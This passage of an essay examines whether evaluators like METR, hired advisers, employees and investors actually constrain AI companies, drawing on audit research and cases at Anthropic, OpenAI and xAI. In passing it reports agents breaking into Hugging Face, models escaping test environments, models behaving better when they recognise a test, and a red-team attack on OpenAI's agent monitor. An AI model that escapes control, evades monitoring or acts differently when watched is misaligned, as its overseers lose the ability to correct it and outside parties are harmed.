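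Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found a related pattern in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply other companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the same individuals had visited before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male. The study was observational, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. The finding about repeat visits is a problem for inspections of AI companies, because an inspector may need months to understand a company's systems and may make friends there in that time.

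### METR's tests and reviews

METR, which helped AI companies devise their safety policies, has moved much closer to the companies since its first tests. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took the tests for audits, so METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it "should not be considered to have 'audited'" either model. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. It couldn't give GPT-4 extra training to bring out hidden abilities, and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI disclosed both limits when it described the tests.

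In October 2025, METR began reviewing Anthropic's arguments that its models were safe enough. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, answered questions in writing and let METR interview its staff. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

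METR's May review of another Anthropic report is the clearest sign that its criticism changed something. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took them into account, with an appendix on the differences. Rewriting a report is a much smaller concession for a company than holding back a model, but readers could see that Anthropic's first argument had not convinced METR. They could not have seen this if METR had only commented on a private draft.

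METR also ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the top that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions. Companies could withdraw from the pilot silently.

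Silent withdrawal can make a whole industry look better than it is. Suppose six companies join an assessment and two leave when they see unflattering drafts. The published report then covers only the four best companies, and readers can't tell that anyone is missing. Nothing suggests this happened in the pilot, but its terms would have kept any withdrawal hidden. The four rivals in the pilot might not have joined a first attempt on any other terms. An evaluator could still let companies withdraw but make withdrawals visible by publishing a list of participants before it starts.

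### Six desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started doing so with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication.

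Using company equipment makes evaluators more dependent on the company, but a developer could reasonably prefer to keep its secrets on its own machines. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The first large result of the new access appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent a little over eleven weeks at Anthropic starting August 12. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing, headcount and the company's use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast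 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

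Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) defended the redactions, saying they protect commercially sensitive information that could help other developers move faster. She conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

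Her reason has some merit, since many safety groups would also rather that Anthropic's rivals did not learn how it had doubled its speed. But the same redaction protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular deletion serves. Redaction also prevents anyone without inside access from doing the kind of re-check that the colleges did in Gujarat.

| Stage | Who could stop it | Redactions | What the public saw |
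|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | The companies, which could keep the findings confidential | The companies decided what METR could disclose | OpenAI's own description of the GPT-4 tests |
| Reviews of Anthropic's reports, October 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic, which supplied the private material | Anthropic cut passages from its public reports but showed them to METR | METR's reviews, in two versions each in March and May |
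| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Any company could withdraw silently | METR disclosed whether redactions mattered to its conclusions | One report on all four |
| Review of October 20, 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication | Anthropic could redact any part but redacted nothing | The whole review |
| Embedded assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic could end the access but not veto the report | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | Conclusions, some evidence and a table of what was missing |

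METR gained the right to publish as its access grew, an improvement on 2023. But in every row, the work depended on a company being willing to keep taking part.

### Who should pay the evaluator?

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers or gifts made at their direction. That rule will matter more once Anthropic's staff start giving away their shares. METR can afford to refuse such donations for now because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts a great deal of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests.

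The ban, as METR states it on its website, covers employees but not shareholders, which leaves a smaller gap. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending it to donors, and Jaan Tallinn, who backs that fund, has invested in Anthropic. METR also promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are deceiving people, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that companies should pay evaluators fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It generally asks for the market price. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any grant or investment outside the evaluation contract from a company it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

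The Gujarat experiment gives each side some support. The honest auditors were well paid, so payment doesn't necessarily corrupt auditors, but the plants could neither choose them nor withhold the money. Apollo's rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but the company can still hire a more agreeable evaluator next year. METR's rules rule out payment, but a company can still decline to invite METR back. Apollo calls its own arrangement suitable until something better exists, and a shared fund that companies must pay into would be an obvious candidate to replace it.

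Anthropic's other main evaluator will have a much larger budget. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture can hire far more people than METR can. It also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it less reason to publish anything that might frighten those businesses. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see, or how they should report it.

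A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. It is harder to call a team operationally independent when it works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, with free access to Anthropic's models.

### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and a second outside investigator after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the breach as its main example of why visiting evaluators come too late. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

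Apollo also argues that the danger depends on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs. An evaluator given only the model can't inspect those procedures. Some models can also recognise a test, and may behave better during one. Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if companies accept its argument. Its point about timing still seems right, since a model can do damage inside a company months before customers can use it.

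METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the breach to the US Senate in September. In October, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to spot misbehaving agents. METR reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. One METR employee had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and also found several new vulnerabilities.

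This kind of testing is probably the most useful thing outsiders do for a company, because the company can fix a specific flaw once it knows about it. But it is weak evidence that outsiders constrain the company. OpenAI already wants to fix its monitoring because it doesn't want its agents breaking into other firms, and it gives up little by letting two people attack the system for three weeks.

Investigating who is to blame is different, because the findings could support lawsuits or embarrass executives. In the United States, a government board investigates plane crashes with or without the airline's consent, whereas OpenAI was able to choose its own investigators. But OpenAI did not control all the evidence, because Hugging Face presumably had its own records of the break-in. Those records could serve the same purpose as the re-checks in Gujarat if the investigators compared them with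 what OpenAI told them. This kind of check is rarely possible, because few failures inside an AI company leave evidence with an outside victim.

### "Is METR a meaningful check?"

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges (2026) replied within days in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not and that METR is nothing like those supervisors.

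METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside, as would one whose managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. By this standard, SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic.

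SE Gyges's essay adds that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. It treats free model use as a form of payment. It also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits there is no proof. Finally, Gyges objects that Anthropic can remove METR at any time, and would have preferred a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers.

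The objection about removal seems to me the strongest of these, though SE Gyges ranks it last.

A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only describe what it sees. But Amodei's proposal was narrower than the banking comparison suggests. He wanted evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models, none of which requires the power to stop anything. SE Gyges calls the comparison a "malicious lie", which is hard to justify because Amodei described the job fairly plainly in the same passage.

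#### What METR wrote while Anthropic held a veto

A review published on October 20 is a reasonable test of whether METR's ties have made it timid. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

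Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked it.

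METR disagreed with the company again two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators who mainly wanted to please the company would be unlikely to have written either review, so the friendships have evidently not stopped METR from disagreeing with it.

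METR's ties to Anthropic may still have affected its judgement in ways that nobody can see. Both reviews agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which was the conclusion that mattered most to its business. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and vetoing a critical review would have looked terrible. A harder test would be a case where METR thought a model too dangerous to use and Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars by agreeing. No such case has become public. The October review was fairly light, and its reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so it reveals little about how months in the same office might affect an evaluator.

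A second opinion would help settle this. Anthropic is already working with Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. If the company gave two of these groups the same confidential evidence and neither saw the other's draft, outsiders could learn something from how much they disagreed, even without seeing the evidence.

The staffing objection is partly right, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks provide about 27 weeks of work, which is very little in a company of thousands. But inspectors don't need to watch everything. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings, and that worked because the auditors couldn't predict which ones would be repeated. A small team at Anthropic could have a similar effect if it chose what to examine and staff didn't know in advance.

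Anthropic does not appear to have been required to invite METR. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not demanded one for the August report. If they had, the decision would at least have been made by people with no shares in the company.

### Inspectors the company can't dismiss

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by December 4.

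Only the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The government could then block a release, but it could miss the problems during development that worry Apollo. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have less to enforce.

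Government evaluators would answer SE Gyges's objection about removal. They could also read what Anthropic redacts without publishing it, so the company could no longer cite its rivals as a reason to withhold evidence from everyone. If they reported to a regulator that could block a model, the regulator could act on their findings, as Gujarat's could by cutting off the power.

Inspectors who have legal power may still not use it. When the Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, it found that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make the bank fix the ones they found. AI evaluators in government would also need rare skills that companies pay very well for, and a future administration could tell them to be lenient with a favoured company.

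A law could combine the two approaches by copying Gujarat's audit experiment. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign groups such as METR and Apollo to companies, and a second group would re-check a sample of the work. The regulator would see both reports in full. The scheme would need enough competent evaluators to make the assignments unpredictable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but only a handful of groups can currently evaluate a frontier developer. Some of their staff also have friends at the companies they would inspect.

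## Advocates who advise or join the companies

AI companies will pay people who can find flaws in AI models or company policies. Someone who joins a frontier developer may improve its decisions from within, but may also have gone easier on the company beforehand while hoping for a job there. The public also loses a critic who could speak freely.

If an advocate influences a company by joining it, the effect should be visible in what the company does afterward. Any softening of the advocate's criticism in the hope of a job should be visible in what they wrote before the move. The loss of a critic is harder to see because it consists of objections that nobody makes. No one appears to have measured these effects at AI companies, but economists have measured how the prospect of a job affects US patent examiners.

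### Patent examiners and their future employers

Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many leave the US patent office after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years an examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. The examiner's name appears on the letters the office sends to the firm, so the firm knows which examiner granted or rejected its application.

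In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked 1,023,669 patent applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners couldn't pick a favoured firm's easiest cases. In the strictest comparison, which adjusted for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's general success, examiners approved about 8.5 more applications per hundred from firms that later hired them. The overall approval rate was 63%.

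Examiners who left were also more generous, by about 5 percentage points, to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have worked but didn't. This suggests that admiring a firm's work, which could lead an examiner both to approve its applications and to want to join it, was not the only reason for the favouritism. The advantage for future employers averaged 16 points in years when the private sector was hiring strongly and 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work, while those who stayed at the office did not.

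The extra patents seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think this requires secret deals, since an examiner may just avoid annoying a potential employer. They also don't recommend banning such moves. Overall, the patents granted by examiners who left received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, so a ban might deter some of the better examiners.

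Research on other professions is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study of credit-rating analysts, who gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined. Studies of bank examiners have tended not to find such favouritism. Law firms that defend companies against the US financial regulator seem to prefer hiring its harsher prosecutors, perhaps because they have shown more skill.

The same could happen in AI. A developer that wants better safety tests has reason to hire the evaluator who embarrassed it. Evaluators also publish only a few reports, which get much closer scrutiny than the many decisions examiners make, since hardly anyone checks those. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a researcher who offends one loses a large share of possible employers. The bias is most likely in choices that readers never see, such as which risk to investigate or which sentence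 to cut from a draft. A study could compare what researchers wrote about their future employer with what they wrote about its rivals in the same years.

### Activists inside companies

Research on activists who work inside companies gives a more hopeful picture. EDF, McDonald's partner on packaging, also runs Climate Corps, a programme that places graduate students in companies, governments and other organisations to work on energy projects, and gives them technical and tactical advice. The programme completed more than 764 projects at 394 organisations between 2008 and 2016.

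In *Advancing Reform*, Schifeling and Soderstrom (2022) used surveys, interviews and records to work out when these students came up with new solutions for their hosts. EDF's help mattered most at organisations that had done either very little or a lot about climate change. Beginners lack expertise and support for the issue, and experienced organisations have settled routines that leave less room for new ideas.

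The study is limited evidence that the students constrained their hosts, because it counted new solutions rather than cuts in emissions, and every host had volunteered. EDF also paid for part of the research. Unlike most safety researchers who join AI companies, the students kept working with EDF during their placements. Someone who leaves a nonprofit for a job at Anthropic usually has no outside organisation supporting them, and their pay depends on the company.

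Outside groups can still help insiders by giving them something specific to ask for. Schifeling and Soderstrom describe earlier research on gay and transgender rights groups that gave employees detailed workplace practices to ask for. If managers refused to adopt them, the employees could use the refusal to challenge the company's claim that it supported equality. A written safety policy can help an AI company's staff in much the same way.

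### Holden Karnofsky and the policy he helped to invent

In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, which he had co-founded, for a think tank. His *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* explains that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company did not announce the hire, but *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported it the next month. By then he was married to Amodei, who is also one of Anthropic's founders.

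He had worked on such policies well before he took the job. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that he developed and pitched the idea with METR in 2023, and began advising Anthropic on its version about a year after the company adopted it. He argues that the policy helped because many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to block dangerous requests. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, someone had to decide which customers to exempt, and partners that sold access to Claude had to run the same filters.

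All of them knew from the policy that the company wanted this done. Later, when staff considered loosening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next report. Karnofsky isn't sure that the filters were worth all the effort. Still, his account is fairly specific evidence that outsiders' ideas can change daily work at a company when someone inside has the job of applying them.

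Karnofsky's most visible influence at Anthropic was on the policy rewrite that removed the company's promise to pause. Before he joined, he had already written that companies could include an escape clause letting them drop their commitments if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models, so it isn't clear that he adopted his employer's view. He says he never expected much from voluntary pauses and mainly hoped the policies would lead to regulation.

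So the job probably doesn't explain Karnofsky's whole position. It is hard to say how much of it his other ties to Anthropic explain, because he had been close to its founders for years before they started the company. Researchers could compare how an examiner treated one firm with how the same examiner treated others, but they can't observe what Karnofsky would think without those ties.

He now says he wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He thinks expensive demands with small benefits will discredit safety work; he doesn't value the business for its own sake. EDF's staff reasoned similarly about McDonald's. This approach makes insiders more persuasive, but it also steers them away from the costly changes that would most clearly constrain the company.

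Some of Karnofsky's thinking has also stayed private, including a document about when a company should pause unilaterally, which he may adapt for publication. It would help people outside Anthropic judge the company's decisions, and a think tank researcher would have had more reason to publish it.

### Joe Carlsmith's objections to his own move

Joe Carlsmith led an Open Philanthropy team that studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. He left for Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives his reasons and an unusually thorough list of objections to them.

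He thought the job suited his skills and would teach him how AI development works in practice. He acknowledged that the work might not address the main danger, because a model that takes over the world would probably be disobeying its constitution.

A broader objection is that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by intensifying the race to build powerful AI. Carlsmith thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. His reason was that it can do things outsiders can't, such as studying the most advanced models and showing other companies how to test them. In a footnote, he said he was wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing good things at a large cost to its business, so he wasn't counting on the company to accept much constraint.

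Some people think safety advocates should concentrate on slowing AI development, and can do this better from outside the companies. Carlsmith agreed that slowing down was extremely important, but said that somebody also has to learn how to make the systems safe, and that companies can support regulation themselves. He had a weaker answer to the worry that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

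Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated over his freedom to speak. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally keeps the communications staff up to date on his plans. He still expected social pressure and confidential information to limit him somewhat, and said he would regard serious limits on his writing as a strong reason to leave.

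He also worried that people would take his move as an endorsement. To prevent this, he wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He added that Anthropic had no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and might one day need to drop out of the race. Few outside critics have been much harsher, so he had evidently not softened his public position to get the job. Readers can compare his later writing with the essay.

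#### The argument over shares

The sharpest disagreement in the comments was about money. One reader argued that a person who judges whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept company shares for now, because he wanted to be able to give money away and cared about his own security and his family. He said he might give up the shares later if his role or the situation changed.

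Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they couldn't recall thinking about it when arguing for commercially costly measures. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The patent study supports the reader's point, because it found a consistent pattern across many examiners without any evidence that they had planned it.

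As a possible remedy, Carlsmith mentioned paying safety staff the same total as their colleagues, but entirely in cash. That would remove the shares without making the jobs less attractive. Staff could still fear losing their salaries, and many would lose the chance of a very large gain, so some would probably object.

### Dan Hendrycks and xAI

An adviser can keep an outside job and take almost no money. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In May 2023 it organised a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, which the heads of several leading AI companies signed. That July he became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI paid him $1 a year, and SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography, says he held no shares in the company.

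This arrangement removes most of the financial conflict that Carlsmith faced, but it gives an adviser little power. A chief executive can ignore an adviser without breaking a contract or losing a vote. Hendrycks could threaten to resign and explain why, which might have embarrassed Musk, who has warned about AI for years.

xAI's record since then has been poor. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. The same month, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, Fortune (2025) reported. Hendrycks disputed one of the critics' claims about it, but outsiders had no published results to check. In early 2026 people used Grok on a large scale to make fake undressed images of real people. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated its overall risk "Unacceptable", though Common Sense had begun its ballot campaign with OpenAI, a competitor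 of xAI, two weeks earlier.

Former staff blame xAI's leadership. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety work, left in February 2026. Ba thanked Musk when he left and gave no sign of a disagreement over safety.

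There is also some evidence that advisers influence companies. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests for misuse, deceptive tendencies and dangerous abilities such as hacking. Hendrycks may have helped bring about the framework, and private advice may have prevented worse failures. But other developers had published such frameworks by then, and California was about to require one, so xAI would probably have written something without him. xAI still received a failing grade in the July 2026 safety index.

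The public evidence suggests that Hendrycks did little to constrain xAI, but there is only weak evidence that the company co-opted him. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI and alleges that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Hendrycks's nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, announced in *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president* that it had hired him. An adviser eager to please Musk probably would not have hired Kim if he knew about the dispute.

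The role may also have helped xAI's reputation, since a new company looks more responsible when it names a well-known safety advocate as its adviser, even before it has done anything. If the adviser stays through repeated failures, outsiders can't tell whether he is preventing worse ones or just making the company look better. An adviser could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to publish a yearly list of the recommendations the company rejected.

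### Resigning as pressure

An employee who resigns over safety deprives the company of some labour and may damage its reputation. One departure barely affects a developer's work. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan, so one researcher is about 0.02% of its staff. An individual therefore has to rely mostly on publicity. Employees have much more influence when they threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023.

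#### Departures from OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI stopped asking departing staff to sign them and released most former employees from theirs. Kokotajlo later started the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

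That was a real concession, but it didn't require OpenAI to build AI differently. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned the same month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. His resignation may have warned the public, but it also left OpenAI with one fewer senior person arguing for caution.

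#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that many people in the field thought AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

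Sceptics often dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which made him harder to dismiss. He still held OpenAI shares, but his posts criticised that company too.

He knew less about Anthropic's conduct than some of the headlines implied. He had worked there for only four months and told Axios he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he had worked on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general knowledge and ability. Anthropic therefore lost someone who was making its models more capable, not a member of its safety teams.

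Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, Huamani reports. The company's alignment lead also said it had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a machine-written summary. Some people evidently do criticise Anthropic while working there, though agreeing with a colleague who has already resigned may be easier than speaking first.

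Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and introduced one with Representative Greg Casar later that month. It has not become law. The resignation may have helped the bill get attention, but Sanders might well have introduced it anyway. He had called for AI regulation before, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments.

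It isn't clear whether Coxon's resignation contributed to Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next big training run. He spoke at the protest outside the company's offices that month, so in his case the movement gained a critic with inside experience.

Employees who don't want to resign can report concerns internally. In March 2026 Anthropic published updated rules that protect staff from retaliation and let them ask informally about possible violations of its safety policy. These rules are useful only if the policy contains promises that someone can break, and Anthropic had removed its most demanding one the month before.

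### Should career advisers send people to AI companies?

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and its job board has listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 a critic complained that these included jobs in IT support, product management and general software engineering. The critic argued that such jobs help companies build more powerful AI, and that describing the listings as "handpicked" made the jobs sound safer than they were. The board did not warn applicants about the companies' part in the AI race.

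Critics also argue that hiring good safety researchers, even for real safety work, makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit other idealistic people and resist stricter laws. If management ignores the researchers' advice, their role is mostly ceremonial.

Supporters reply that if safety advocates stayed out, the companies would have fewer people worried about AI's dangers. Engineers may take those dangers more seriously if they have lunch with someone who studies them. Insiders learn things that outsiders can't, and can keep a record or expose wrongdoing if the company becomes reckless. They will also already be there if its leaders later become more willing to listen. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued that a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures that its competitors then copy.

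People often defend these jobs by saying that the company would have hired someone else anyway. If the next-best applicant for an engineering job would have been 90% as productive, the person 80,000 Hours sends adds only a tenth of an engineer's output. But the same reasoning applies to safety jobs, so it lowers the estimated benefit as well as the estimated harm, unless people who care about safety do something in the job that the other applicant wouldn't.

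The type of job therefore matters, because worry about AI risk can change the decisions of a researcher with authority over safety tests but has little effect on the work of an IT technician. Coxon is a partial exception, since he drew more attention to AI risk by leaving a capabilities job than most safety researchers do by staying in theirs. But his case is rare, and he had spent three years at the two companies before he spoke out.

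80,000 Hours has moved partway towards its critics' position. It removed one of the jobs they had complained about in 2023, a software engineering post that looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. In mid-2024, after the resignations at OpenAI, the head of its job board wrote that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI and would list only the company's information security and direct safety jobs. It still refused to drop OpenAI altogether, arguing that a company whose overall direction is bad can still offer good jobs.

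That is a reasonable limit if safety staff have real influence, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Karnofsky's account shows that they can get expensive safeguards built when the company has already said it wants them. There is much less evidence that they can stop a profitable project the company's leaders want to continue. An adviser could help applicants by asking former employees which of their safety recommendations the company rejected, and publishing the answers beside the job listings.

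## Founding and financing AI companies

Some people who feared what AI companies might build helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, or funded them early on, hoping that careful people would lead the field.

### Why back a company you fear?

The argument assumes that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. If so, a careful company among the leaders can do things a nonprofit can't. Its researchers can study the most advanced models before outsiders have them. Rivals may copy its precautions, especially if customers and job applicants like them. Lawmakers may be less easily persuaded that a rule would be impossible to follow if a leading company already follows it.

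Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, said he wants to "displace money that doesn't care." Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, which quotes him, put his investments at more than $100 million in over 100 companies. If a start-up wants $100 million and has offers for more, $20 million from a safety-minded investor replaces $20 million from others. The company grows no faster, but one of its shareholders now asks about safety. Tallinn told Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcast host, that he also keeps his stakes small to avoid speeding companies up.

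Tallinn has written that he spends the proceeds on AI safety. His shares should gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks that spending is most needed. He acknowledges that the money could come too late, because shares in a private company are hard to sell.

Critics answer that every new company attracts more money and engineers to the work and gives the existing companies another rival to fear. In a later interview, in April 2026, Tallinn told Hsu that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. Tallinn said the plan failed once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and others, entered the race. A company 12 months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for almost a year and still be first, but if a new company gets within three months of it, it can stop for only three.

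An investment also looks like an endorsement. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for decades, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

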